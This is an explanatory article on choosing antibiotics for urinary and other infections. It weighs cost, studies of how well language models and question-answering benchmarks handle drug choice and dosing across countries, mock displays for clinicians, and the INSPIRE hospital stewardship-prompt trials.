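Expected cost leaves out harm to other people. Ciprofloxacin is cheap and often works, but it makes later infections more likely to resist the drug, in the same patient and possibly in others. An economist could add a charge for resistance to each drug's price, though nobody can measure that charge well. The Boston algorithm made the same trade-off without putting it in dollars, by weighing coverage against the use of broad-spectrum drugs.

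Price matters least when the patient is very ill, because treatment failure can be fatal. In the 2025 US guideline, Trautner and colleagues considered costs, resources and the practicalities of giving the drugs for complicated infections without sepsis. For sepsis, they put early effective treatment first and left stewardship until the laboratory results arrive.

### Prescriptions that patients do not collect

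The formula assumes that the patient takes the drug. Some patients leave the pharmacy without it when they learn the price, and the doctor may never know. Even a few such patients can change which drug comes out better in a comparison.

The more expensive of the two invented drugs loses its advantage once about 4% of patients fail to collect it, assuming that everyone collects the cheaper one and that an untreated infection fails to clear 70% of the time. That 70% is close to the share of women on placebo who still had symptoms in the trials that NICE reviewed. If 10% of patients don't collect the more expensive drug, its overall failure rate rises from 8% to 14.2%, and its expected cost rises from 8.2 to about 10.2, above the cheaper drug's 9.

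The price a patient pays belongs in the clinical decision as much as the failure rate does. In England patients pay the same flat charge for every drug on the list, which can discourage a patient from collecting any of them but gives her no reason to prefer one. An American doctor would need to know the patient's insurance plan to work out the price. The question about urinary infections leaves out the plan, as well as her age and kidney function.

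Shortages have a similar effect, and some are also related to price. If wholesalers charge more for a drug than the NHS pays, pharmacies lose money on each pack. Community Pharmacy England, which represents pharmacies, asks them in *Prices for next set of Category H products* (2026) to report Category H drugs that they cannot buy at or below the Tariff price. It can then ask the government for a price concession, a temporary increase in what the NHS pays. Category H began in March 2026 and includes none of the drugs in the English table, but the process shows that a drug can be unavailable at the Tariff price and still available at a higher one.

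Software with no connection to pharmacy stock data cannot check whether a drug is available, but it can name a substitute, as NICE does for modified-release nitrofurantoin.

### Cost in AI recommendations

None of the nine question-answering systems and datasets that Kell and colleagues reviewed in 2021 met the review's third criterion, which covers drug availability and funding. The prediction studies have done little more to account for these factors. The Boston algorithm's score does not include price. Howard and colleagues did include cost, but it had little effect on the rankings by the British clinicians in their study, possibly because those clinicians' patients pay the same for every drug. American doctors whose patients would pay hundreds of dollars might rank the drugs differently.

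Neither study tested whether a price shown beside a recommendation changes what doctors prescribe or whether patients collect it.

### Whether cost belongs in clinical advice

Many doctors would rather keep cost out of antibiotic recommendations. Their duty is to the patient, and an insurer or hospital that buys the software has a reason to steer them towards cheap drugs. If a system blends price and effectiveness into one score, a doctor who sees only the top result cannot tell whether a better drug was ranked lower because of its price. This is a serious worry, and an algorithm could hide a preference for cheap drugs more easily than a printed formulary could.

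If a recommendation leaves out cost, the pharmacist or insurer raises it later, when the doctor has moved on to another patient, and a drug the patient cannot get does not treat the infection. Guideline panels, including NICE's and the US panel, already consider cost.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the system keeps the patient's costs apart from the payer's. The doctor needs to know what the patient would pay, whether the drug is in stock and whether it is on her insurer's list, because these affect whether she gets treated at all. The payer's savings are a reason to choose the cheaper of two drugs that would suit her equally well, which is how NICE uses price for children. They are a much weaker reason to choose a drug that is less likely to work, and a system that recommends one on that basis should tell the doctor.

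## What tests of medical question-answering systems measure and miss

A system can ignore a drug's price, the patient's kidney function and the local resistance rate and still score full marks on most of the tests researchers have used. To mark thousands of answers cheaply, researchers need questions with short, fixed answers, and a drug name is much easier to mark than a prescription.

### How tests mark short answers

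Much of this research has relied on two collections of questions, BioASQ and PubMedQA. A panel of experts writes four kinds of question for the series of BioASQ competitions: yes or no, factoid, list and summary. The table shows a common measure for each kind, applied to invented answers about cystitis.

| Question | Reference answer | System's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: does trimethoprim treat cystitis? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
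| Factoid: which antibiotic treats cystitis? | Trimethoprim | First nitrofurantoin, then trimethoprim | 0.5 |
| List: which antibiotics treat cystitis? | Nitrofurantoin, trimethoprim, pivmecillinam, fosfomycin | Nitrofurantoin, trimethoprim, ciprofloxacin | 0.57 |
| Summary: how should a woman take trimethoprim? | Trimethoprim 200 mg twice a day for 3 days | Trimethoprim 200 mg twice a day for 7 days | 0.89 |

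The factoid score is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer in the system's ranked list. The list score is F1, which combines precision (2 of the system's 3 items are right) with recall (it found 2 of the 4 reference items):

**F1** = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The summary score is a simple form of ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words two texts share. Here the two texts share eight of nine words.

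These scores can mislead a clinician. In Nottingham, where nitrofurantoin is the first choice, the better answer to the factoid question gets half marks because the reference answer is another drug. An answer that would give a woman the course length meant for a man scores 89% on ROUGE. BioASQ's experts grade the summaries by hand as well, which should catch a wrong number of days. BioASQ also scores whether a system found the right documents, but in a separate phase.

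PubMedQA takes its questions from the titles of research papers, such as "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" The system reads the paper's abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Its score is mainly the share of answers that match an expert's. A correct "yes" gives the conclusion of one study but not the statin, dose or patients involved. The system also does not have to decide whether that study deserves more weight than others.

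### The 2024 review of 79 studies

*Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care* (Kell, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) applied the six criteria from the 2021 paper to 79 studies published before February 2023. Only eight studies fully met any of the criteria. Five systems used reliable sources, two gave a rationale for their answers, and one dealt properly with conflicting evidence.

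According to the review, no system showed users a measure of confidence in its answers or sources. Nearly all of them had a rough one, the score they calculated to choose between possible answers. The review also credits one system with communicating uncertainty, which is slightly inconsistent. That system may have shown that studies disagreed without rating its own answer.

The questions were often unrealistic. Only five studies used questions that clinicians had asked during consultations, and nine used questions that the researchers had written themselves. One simplified question was "How to beat recurrent UTIs?" Kell and colleagues judged 85% of the systems to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of such questions. Only seven studies had users evaluate the system.

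Most systems treated a major guideline and a letter to the editor as equally good sources. In two studies, ranking articles by the strength of their evidence improved accuracy. These results somewhat support Kell and colleagues' first criterion, though they concern finding the right article, not prescribing the right drug.

The review covers older software. Nine of its studies used early language models, mostly to find or rank passages of text. Doctors now mainly use models that write whole answers, which can include a dose and a reason as easily as a drug name. Tests of these models need to score the dose and the reason too.

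### An exam question about a pregnant woman

One exam question about a urinary infection appears repeatedly in research on language models. It comes from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, and *To Generate or to Retrieve?* (2024) prints it in full. A 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has had burning on urination for a day, and it has worsened despite extra water and cranberry extract. She otherwise feels well, has a temperature of 36.5°C and has no tenderness over the kidneys. The options are ampicillin, ceftriaxone, doxycycline and nitrofurantoin, and the correct answer is nitrofurantoin.

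The question supplies five of the ten patient facts that can change the choice of drug: age, sex, week of pregnancy, symptoms and severity. It gives little information about other illnesses and none about kidney function, allergies, other medicines, or recent antibiotics and cultures. Unlike an exam candidate, a doctor cannot assume that the missing facts give no cause for concern.

The four answer options also make the question easier. Pregnancy rules out doxycycline, and few doctors would give ceftriaxone, an injection, for a mild bladder infection, so a model only has to choose nitrofurantoin over ampicillin. Doctors' questions don't come with a list of options, and doctors also need the dose, the length of the course and a reminder to send a urine sample, which the test doesn't score.

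*Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) tested DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 100 MedQA questions. The model got 93 right, including this one. It rejected doxycycline because of the pregnancy, ceftriaxone as too broad, and ampicillin because resistance is common. It had no local figure for ampicillin resistance, but resistance is common in enough places that it could answer correctly without one.

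Moëll and colleagues credit the model with knowing that doctors avoid nitrofurantoin in the first and third trimesters, whereas NICE advises against it only at term. The exam cannot detect this difference because both rules lead to nitrofurantoin at 22 weeks, although they would lead to different drugs at 30 weeks. Repeating the question with only the week changed would show which rule a model follows, and whether it takes the week into account at all.

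A model may also answer correctly from memory. The question has been public for years, sometimes with its answer printed below it, so both may be in the training data of newer models. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) translated a collection of questions that included MedQA into many languages and compared 56 models in 12 languages. Nearly all the models did much worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the questions' original language. Translation should not change the medical knowledge a question requires, so part of a high English score probably reflects familiarity with English medical text.

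Exam scores have also become too high to separate the best models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and combines medical tests, re-ran eight candidate tests and dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the models scored close to the maximum.

### Tests that hold facts back

*MediQ* (2024) turned exam questions into conversations. One model plays the patient and another plays the doctor, according to *ALFA* (2025), which also used MediQ. The doctor model starts with a few facts and decides at each turn whether to ask for another or give a final answer. Llama-3 and GPT-4 had difficulty gathering the facts they needed. Telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses less accurate, according to a later summary in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026).

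Yang and Wu tested the newer models Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the facts about 50 invented patients, without telling it how much was missing. The model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a doctor. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. When they had all the facts, Qwen still asked for more in half the cases, while Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92%.

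Letting Qwen choose the extra fact did not help much. It reached the right diagnosis in 44% of cases, against 38% when the researchers revealed a fact at random, a difference that could be due to chance. Yang and Wu also compared Qwen with a version that could only diagnose or abstain. Being able to ask or hand over prevented 14 of that version's 32 wrong diagnoses, but also 43 of its 105 correct ones.

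These were not the strongest models of 2026, and Yang and Wu ran the GPT model with its reasoning switched off. The cases were about diagnosis, and nobody had established which action was right in each situation. Asking may be easier when choosing an antibiotic, where about ten facts cover most of what can go wrong.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, takes another approach. A model writes the next reply in a health conversation, and a second model marks the reply against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation. Useful content earns points and harmful content loses them:

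**Score** = points earned ÷ maximum points available

Some criteria reward the model for asking about a missing fact. Suppose a doctor asks which antibiotic to use for a urinary infection, and the criteria give 5 points each for naming a suitable drug, giving its dose and duration, and asking whether the patient is pregnant. The reply "Nitrofurantoin 100 mg modified-release twice a day for 3 days" earns 10 of the 15 points (67%), although it would be wrong for a pregnant woman at term.

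*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test of the same type, calls this scoring compensatory because strength on one criterion makes up for failure on another. It instead sets a threshold and considers the criteria together. It also notes that HealthBench does not cover Chinese guidelines. Neither format can show whether a model makes good use of the answer to a question it asks if the conversation ends with the reply that the examiners mark.

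HealthBench no longer separates current models well, so *InclusionMed* replaced it with HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with clinicians. The scoring adjusts for length because longer replies tend to earn more points. The table gives results for three leading models and the median of the ten models that did best across all of *InclusionMed*'s tests.

| Model | Assessment and diagnosis | Treatment planning | Medical calculation |
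|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 63.3 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59.4 | 53.8 | 54.0 |
| Median of ten | 59.1 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

All ten models scored lower on treatment than on diagnosis, and calculation had the lowest median of the six kinds of expertise in the test. Dosing by kidney function or body weight requires both treatment planning and calculation. Even the best models miss many of the things that doctors thought a good reply should contain. The scores are not percentages of correct answers, however, so a score of 63 does not mean that 37% of the advice was wrong.

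*InclusionMed* also includes PhysicianBench, in which a model works inside a simulated patient record, looks up the facts itself and then acts on them. This is closer to real prescribing than an exam question, because the model has to find the kidney result in the record without anyone pointing it out. A model passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. Eight of the ten models again did worse on treatment than on diagnosis. Clinical reasoning accounted for 469 of their 912 failed checkpoints, though it was also the skill the test checked most often.

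Where care takes place matters much less in these tests. *InclusionMed* could identify the country for 338 of its 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were American. A model could therefore do very well on these tests while giving an English doctor the answer that applies in the United States.

### Twenty-four cases in four countries

Nguyen, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *GP or ChatGPT?*, tested whether language models adapt their answers to the doctor's country. They gave 24 written cases from general practice, including urinary infections, sore throats, pneumonia and dental infections, to one general practitioner each in Ireland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Norway. They gave the same cases to six models and told them which country the doctor worked in. Each answer had to include a diagnosis, whether to prescribe an antibiotic, which one, the dose and duration, advice for the patient,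 and the guideline.

The researchers scored the drug, the dose and duration, and the reference separately. The table shows the models' results against American guidelines and the doctors' results against their own countries' guidelines.

| | Right drug | Right dose and duration | Right guideline cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 50% | 92% |
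| Copilot | 92% | 50% | 38% |
| Gemini | 83% | 8% | 83% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 83% | 58% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 (smallest version) | 50% | 0% | 29% |
| Four doctors | 58–92% | 50–75% | 100% |

Gemini did as well as most of the doctors when scored on the drug alone, but it gave the full regimen correctly in only 8% of cases. A doctor who copied its answers would usually have prescribed the wrong amount or the wrong number of days. Some of those errors may be less serious than they sound, because a single score covers dose and duration, so the right dose for five days instead of three counts as a complete failure.

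Only 12 of the 24 cases called for an antibiotic, so Gemini's 8% is one case and ChatGPT's 75% is nine. With so few cases, ChatGPT's 95% interval runs from about 47% to 91%, and the interval for a doctor who got six of the twelve doses right would run from about 25% to 75%. The study therefore cannot show that ChatGPT dosed better than such a doctor. Gemini's interval, about 1% to 35%, lies entirely below ChatGPT's.

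The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. Each country had one doctor, with no special interest in antibiotics, who wrote down what they would do in daily practice. A doctor who deliberately departed from the guideline would have lost a mark.

The models' results became worse outside the United States. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models.

| Guidelines | Right drug | Right dose and duration | Right guideline cited |
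|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50–100% | 0–75% | 29–100% |
| United Kingdom | 50–100% | 8–92% | 4–96% |
| Ireland | 58–100% | 0–50% | 4–54% |
| Norway | 50–67% | 0–17% | 0–13% |

ChatGPT cited a reference for nearly every Irish case but the right Irish guideline in only two of 24 (8%). It gave the right dose and duration in 17% of the Irish cases and 75% of the American ones. Claude was the main exception. Under British guidelines it chose the right drug every time and the right dose and duration in 92% of cases, which was better than any of the doctors did under their own guidelines.

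The choice of drug was more reliable than the dose because countries largely agree on which drugs to use but differ on details, such as how long to give nitrofurantoin for cystitis. A model trained on guidelines from many countries can easily recommend the right drug for the number of days used in another country.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that models' replies repeated patients' names or initials from the cases, which the researchers treated as a leak of personal data.

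The article dates the tests to August 2025, but it appeared in March 2025. The year is probably a misprint for 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were current. Some ranges in the abstract also differ from those in the tables, and the figures above come from the tables. The models are now more than two years old, a long time in this field.

### Newer models and Georgian dentistry

In *Guideline Concordance of Antibiotic Recommendations From Large Language Models in Dentistry*, Alkhanishvili, Gogilashvili and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in September 2026 with the free versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. They wrote 20 dental cases, half of which called for an antibiotic, and submitted each in English and in Georgian. They found no Georgian guideline on the subject, so they scored the answers mainly against Scottish guidance.

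| | English | Georgian |
|---|---|---|
| All parts correct | 57 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Right drug | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Right dose and frequency | 26 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Right length | 25 of 27 | 15 of 27 |
| Right dose and length together | 24 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

The English result suggests that, in standard cases, systems can now give a drug's full regimen almost as reliably as they can name the drug. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the best model gave the correct dose and duration in 75% of the American cases, while the three free systems in Alkhanishvili and colleagues' study of dental infections together did so 89% of the time. The comparison is rough because dental infections involve fewer drugs than general practice, and Alkhanishvili and colleagues accepted a range of days if it included the right number.

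In Georgian, most of the errors came from choosing the wrong drug. In eight of the nine answers with the wrong drug, the models chose co-amoxiclav first, and in the other they chose a combination of two drugs. Both choices are broader than the guidance accepts. The researchers marked the dose and length wrong whenever the drug was wrong, which exaggerates the difference in the dose and length rows. Among Georgian answers with an accepted drug, only two doses and three lengths were wrong.

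All 360 answers, including repeat runs, were scored as right about whether to start an antibiotic. But in 48 of the 60 first-run answers to cases that needed no antibiotic, the model offered a back-up prescription in case the patient got worse. If the researchers had counted those offers as prescribing, only 12 of the 60 answers would have been scored as right.

Their prompt asked for the drug, dose, frequency, length of treatment and warning signs, and Nguyen and colleagues also asked for each part. Both studies therefore show whether a model can give the dose when asked, but not whether it would volunteer the dose to a doctor who only types "Which antibiotic should I use for urinary tract infections?" The dental cases were also complete enough that no model asked a clarifying question, though the researchers had prepared a reply in case one did.

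### Following a guideline from another country

National guidelines conflict on brain and spine imaging, as they do on nitrofurantoin. For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 imaging cases in which an American guideline and one from France, Britain, Canada or Europe recommended different things. OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and China's DeepSeek R1 each followed the American guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. Asking in French reduced this only slightly, to between 24 and 26.

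The researchers then told each model which guideline to follow and tried two ways of helping it. The table shows how often the models correctly followed non-American guidelines.

| | Guideline's name only | With web search | With the guideline's full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 37% | 80% | 90% |
| Mistral Large | 30% | 63% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30% | 50% | 87% |

A doctor in Nottingham who tells a model to "follow the Nottinghamshire guide" may therefore get another guideline's recommendations under that guide's name. Attaching the guide should work much better. The researchers chose cases in which the guidelines disagree, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be lower. They tested these models in spring 2025, and newer ones probably cover more foreign guidelines. MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026, did even worse, with one correct answer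 in 30 when the researchers named a foreign guideline in English.

### Patient records with guidelines and doctors' rules

Written cases come with the relevant facts already picked out, unlike hospital records. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on the admission notes and the liver and kidney results of 331 patients with pneumonia at two hospitals in Beijing. Two respiratory physicians reviewed each record and settled on a reference treatment, and the researchers compared the model's recommendations with it using F1. A dose counted as right if it was within 5% of the reference and the frequency and route also matched.

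The study tested the model alone and with three kinds of help: passages from Chinese pneumonia guidelines, the five most similar past patients and their treatments, and rules written by physicians about contraindications and poor kidney or liver function. The scores come from 70 patients at the first hospital.

| Help given to the model | Drug only | Drug and dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.41 |
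| Guideline passages | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Similar past patients | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Physicians' rules | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Each kind of help raised the score, and the three together raised it most. At the second hospital, with 98 patients, the full system scored 0.86 for choosing the drug and 0.85 for drug and dose, while the model alone scored 0.42 and 0.31. Quinolones, ciprofloxacin's class, made up 72% of the antibiotics there, so the choice was easier to predict. The physicians based the reference treatments on what the hospitals had prescribed, so a high score partly measures agreement with local habits. A model given examples of similar past patients would learn those habits whether or not they are good.

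The physicians reviewed 45 of the system's errors and considered 43 of them safe but not ideal. In the two potentially unsafe ones, the model did not adequately account for the patient's liver or kidney function, although it had the laboratory results. The full system also scored lower on drug and dose together in patients with liver or kidney impairment (0.71) than in others (0.79), but the group was so small that the difference could be due to chance. The records lacked reliable body weights, so the study could not test doses that depend on weight.

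### A model with local resistance data

Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, tested an OpenAI model on 493 admissions to a Bucharest hospital between 2020 and 2024, most of them for pneumonia. The prompt included resistance data from the hospital's own laboratory. The model recommended a treatment for the first 24 hours of each admission, and the researchers compared its answers, which no doctor saw, with what the doctors had prescribed.

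The main measure was whether a treatment broke a set of stewardship rules, which barred three kinds of broad-spectrum drug unless the record showed severe illness or a risk of resistant bacteria. The doctors' treatments broke the rules in 17.0% of admissions and the model's in 4.9%. The doctors' treatments included at least one of these drugs in 58.6% of admissions and the model's in 39.6%.

A model could follow such rules by giving everyone a narrow drug that often fails. For 158 patients, the laboratory had identified a bacterium and tested the relevant drugs against it. In those tests, the model's treatment worked for 110 patients (70%) and the doctors' for 97 (61%). This suggests that the model did not sacrifice coverage to spare broad-spectrum drugs. But two-thirds of the admissions had no usable result, and doctors culture some patients more readily than others, so these 158 patients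 may not be representative.

The doctors may also have had good reasons that they did not record, such as a patient who looked sicker than the measurements indicated. The rules assess how restrained a prescription is, and a doctor who suspects sepsis has reason to be less restrained than they allow. The model's drugs would have cost about €2,600 in total for the first 24 hours, against €4,700 for the doctors' drugs, but the difference at the median admission was only €1.43.

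Comparing the model with the doctors cannot show how much the laboratory figures helped. To find out, researchers would have to run the same model on the same patients with and without those figures, as Zhang and colleagues did for guideline passages.

These results are encouraging but indirect evidence for a doctor who wants to use a current model with a local guideline. The full text of a guideline closed most of the gap for imaging, and laboratory data was associated with more restrained prescribing in Bucharest. But the imaging and pneumonia studies mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, the Bucharest study appeared in April 2026, and none of them covered cystitis in general practice. The dental study tested the newest systems, but their prompts included no local guideline, and the researchers had written the patient's relevant facts into every question.

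## How to show a clinician the basis of a recommendation

A system can find the right drug, dose and resistance figure and still fail if the doctor does not take them in. Clinicians who look up an answer usually spend less than three minutes on it, according to studies that Kell and colleagues cite, and the Iowa family doctors of the 1990s spent a median of one minute. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so they can read an answer of about 120 words in half of that one minute.

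Every added fact makes the recommendation longer. A full account of a simple bladder infection would include ten patient facts, four or five drugs with their doses, a guideline, the resistance figures and their biases, and the prices. A doctor who skims that much text may miss the most important line, such as a warning about spironolactone.

### A layered display

Software can show a few lines at once and keep the rest a tap away.

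| Layer | What it contains | When the doctor sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Drug, form, dose, frequency and length, or "no antibiotic" | Always |
| Patient facts | The facts that the system used, and those it lacked | Always |
| Source | Issuing body, document and date | Always |
| Local resistance | The percentage, with the bacterium, place, period and kind of sample | When it affects the choice |
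| Alternatives | Other suitable drugs, and what would change the advice | In brief at first, in full on a tap |
| Full text | The guideline, the trials behind it and the laboratory's methods | On request |

The visible part can reasonably be limited to facts that could change this patient's prescription. Kidney function needs only a few words for a healthy woman of 30. If a woman's result is close to the limit, the doctor needs the number, the equation used, the date of the blood test and the limit. The display is therefore longer for more complicated patients.

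The patient facts come before the source because the doctor can check them without opening anything. If the screen reads "not pregnant (assumed)" and the patient is 22 weeks pregnant, the doctor will see the error at once. Few doctors could tell from memory whether a resistance rate of 26% is correct. The FDA guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) also recommends that software point out missing or unexpected patient data and warns against information overload.

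Colour can help a clinician check the source text more quickly. In mock-ups by Kell and colleagues, matching words in the question and the answer have the same colour, and a yellow box marks the passage that gives the flucloxacillin dose for a five-year-old.

### Two mock displays

The first display is for a healthy woman of 30 with cystitis in an English general practice. The resistance figures are invented.

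| | |
|---|---|
| **Recommendation** | **Nitrofurantoin 100 mg modified-release, by mouth, twice a day for 3 days**, with food. If her symptoms are mild, consider a back-up prescription. |
| **Used** | Woman, 30. Pain on urination, cloudy urine. No fever or pain in the side. No regular medicines. |
| **Not known** | Pregnancy: assumed not. Kidney function: never tested, assumed normal. |
| **Source** | NICE NG109, 2018; summary reissued May 2025. |
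| **Local resistance** | *E. coli*, GP urine samples, this area, July–September 2026: nitrofurantoin 2% (invented), trimethoprim 26% (invented). |
| **Alternative** | Trimethoprim 200 mg twice a day for 3 days, if low risk of resistance. |
| **Would change the advice** | Pregnancy: 7 days, plus a urine sample; not at term. Fever or pain in the side: possible kidney infection, so a different drug. |
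| **On request** | NICE's full table; how the laboratory counted its samples. |

Without its last row, the table is just over 100 words long and takes less than half a minute to read. The first row alone is enough to write the prescription.

The second display is for the 82-year-old woman from the dosing example, whose eGFR of 42 is just below NICE's threshold for nitrofurantoin. The date of her blood test, the gap in her allergy record and the resistance figures are made up.

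| | |
|---|---|
| **Answer first** | Any penicillin allergy? The record does not show. |
| **Recommendation** | **If no: pivmecillinam 400 mg once, then 200 mg three times a day, 3 days in total. If yes: fosfomycin 3 g, one sachet, once only.** Send a urine sample before the first dose. |
| **Why not the usual drugs** | Nitrofurantoin: eGFR 42, below NICE's limit of 45. Trimethoprim: resistance is common at her age. |
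| **Used** | Woman, 82, 55 kg. New pain on urination, no fever. eGFR 42 (2009 equation) and creatinine clearance 31, from a blood test on 12 October 2026. |
| **Not known** | Earlier urine cultures: none in this record. |
| **Source** | NICE NG109, 2018; summary reissued May 2025. |
| **Local resistance** | *E. coli*, GP urine samples, women 65 and over, this area, October 2025 to September 2026: trimethoprim 33% (invented), pivmecillinam 6% (invented), fosfomycin 3% (invented). |
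| **Would change the advice** | An earlier culture susceptible to trimethoprim. A repeat eGFR of 45 or more. Fever or pain in the side. |
| **On request** | NICE's full table; both kidney calculations. |

This display runs to about 140 words, over the word limit, but a wrong choice could do her more harm. It starts with a question because the choice of drug depends on the answer. It also explains why the system rejected nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim. Otherwise, a doctor who expects one of them might think pivmecillinam was a mistake and prescribe the usual drug.

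Nobody has tested these two layouts on doctors. The nearest large experiments used a much shorter message.

### The INSPIRE trials

INSPIRE (Intelligent Stewardship Prompts to Improve Real-Time Empiric Antibiotic Selection) was a set of four trials in hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare, the largest private chain of community hospitals in the United States. The researchers randomised whole hospitals, so doctors who worked together either all saw the prompts or all worked without them. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) covered patients admitted with a UTI to 59 hospitals. The same hospitals took part at the same time in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (2024). Two later trials in 92 hospitals compared 2023 with 2019: *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized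 With Abdominal Infection* (2025) and *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue Infection* (2025).

The prompt worked in four steps:

1. A doctor ordered a broad-spectrum antibiotic in the first three days for an adult outside intensive care, and entered the reason for the order.
2. The software estimated the chance that the infection involved the kind of bacterium that calls for that drug. For vancomycin, this was MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*. For a carbapenem, it was mainly bacteria that make enzymes against penicillins and cephalosporins.
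3. If the estimate was below 10%, a prompt recommended a narrower drug and offered to swap the order with one click. In the UTI trial the narrower drug was ceftriaxone.
4. The doctor accepted the swap or went ahead with the original order.

The software gave no prompt if the doctor had already chosen a narrower drug, or if the patient's risk was 10% or more. An expert panel chose the 10% threshold. For the UTI trial, the risk estimates came from the records of 304,584 earlier patients with UTIs. The researchers considered more than 50 characteristics, including previous resistant bacteria, earlier antibiotics and each hospital's own rate of resistant infection.

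The prompt gave an absolute risk, such as 4%, and avoided comparisons with other patients. Gohil and colleagues argued in the abdominal trial that relative risks make doctors overestimate the danger. "Three times the usual risk" sounds alarming, but if the usual risk is 2%, it means 6%.

The main measure was days of treatment with broad-spectrum drugs during the first three days in hospital. Two such drugs given on each of the three days counted as six days of treatment. The table compares the change in hospitals that had prompts to the change in the other hospitals. Patient counts include people admitted before the prompts began.

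| Infection | Hospitals | Patients | Reduction in broad-spectrum treatment (95% interval) | Moved to intensive care, usual practice / prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTI | 59 | 127,403 | 17% (11 to 23) | 4.0% / 3.7% |
| Pneumonia | 59 | 96,451 | 28% (22 to 34) | 6.9% / 6.7% |
| Abdominal | 92 | 198,480 | 35% (29 to 40) | 3.6% / 3.4% |
| Skin and soft tissue | 92 | 118,562 | 28% (21 to 33) | 3.0% / 3.0% |

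In the UTI trial, broad-spectrum treatment fell from 392 to 326 days per 1,000 patient-days in the hospitals with prompts and rose from 431 to 446 in the others. A later analysis of all four trials found that the prompts reduced unnecessary broad-spectrum treatment throughout the hospital stay, according to CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*.

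The effect was smaller where resistance was more common. In the skin trial, the software rated more than 95% of patients as low-risk for resistant gut-type bacteria and *Pseudomonas*, but only about 76% as low-risk for MRSA. Use of vancomycin, the drug against MRSA, fell by about 10%, while use of the drugs in the main measure fell by 28%.

### How safe the narrower drugs were

The prompts did not noticeably lengthen hospital stays or increase transfers to intensive care. In the UTI trial, the mean stay was 6.5 days with prompts and 6.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. About the same share of patients later needed a broader drug, 10.0% with prompts and 10.2% without.

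These results do not rule out a small harm. In the pneumonia trial, the interval for the rate of transfer to intensive care extends to a relative increase of 21%. With a starting rate of 6.9%, that would be one or two extra transfers per 100 patients.

The 2025 trials set in advance how much worse results could be with the prompts for them to still be considered as safe as usual practice. For transfers to intensive care, the limit was a rate 1.1 times as high. The abdominal trial estimated 1.10 (90% interval 0.99 to 1.23), which Gohil and colleagues called indeterminate. The skin trial estimated 1.14 (1.00 to 1.31) and reported no evidence of inferiority, but its interval also crosses the limit. For length of stay, the skin trial's result crossed the limit too, but the abdominal trial's did not. Both estimates for intensive care are above 1 because transfers fell more in the comparison hospitals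 between 2019 and 2023. The shares of patients transferred in 2023 were almost identical in the two groups of hospitals, which is reassuring.

All four trials also left out patients who went to intensive care within the first two days. If a narrow first drug had made some patients deteriorate quickly, the main analysis would have missed them. The researchers reran the analysis including patients who went to intensive care on the second day, and the results hardly changed.

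### How often doctors override alerts

Doctors rejected most of the prompts. In the UTI trial, prompts appeared for 2,592 patients, about 9% of those in the hospitals that used them, and doctors switched 267 of these patients (10.3%) to a narrower drug. They switched 12.5% for pneumonia, 12.2% for abdominal infections and 9.5% for skin infections. These rates are within the usual range for medical software. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

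A prompt that doctors reject nine times out of ten can still change prescribing, because doctors may start to choose differently before it appears. In the pneumonia trial, doctors' first choice was a broad-spectrum drug for 26.1% of patients in hospitals with prompts and 35.5% in the others. At the 35.5% rate, doctors in the hospitals with prompts would have first chosen one for about 2,150 more patients. That is more than three times the 591 patients whose orders the prompts themselves changed.

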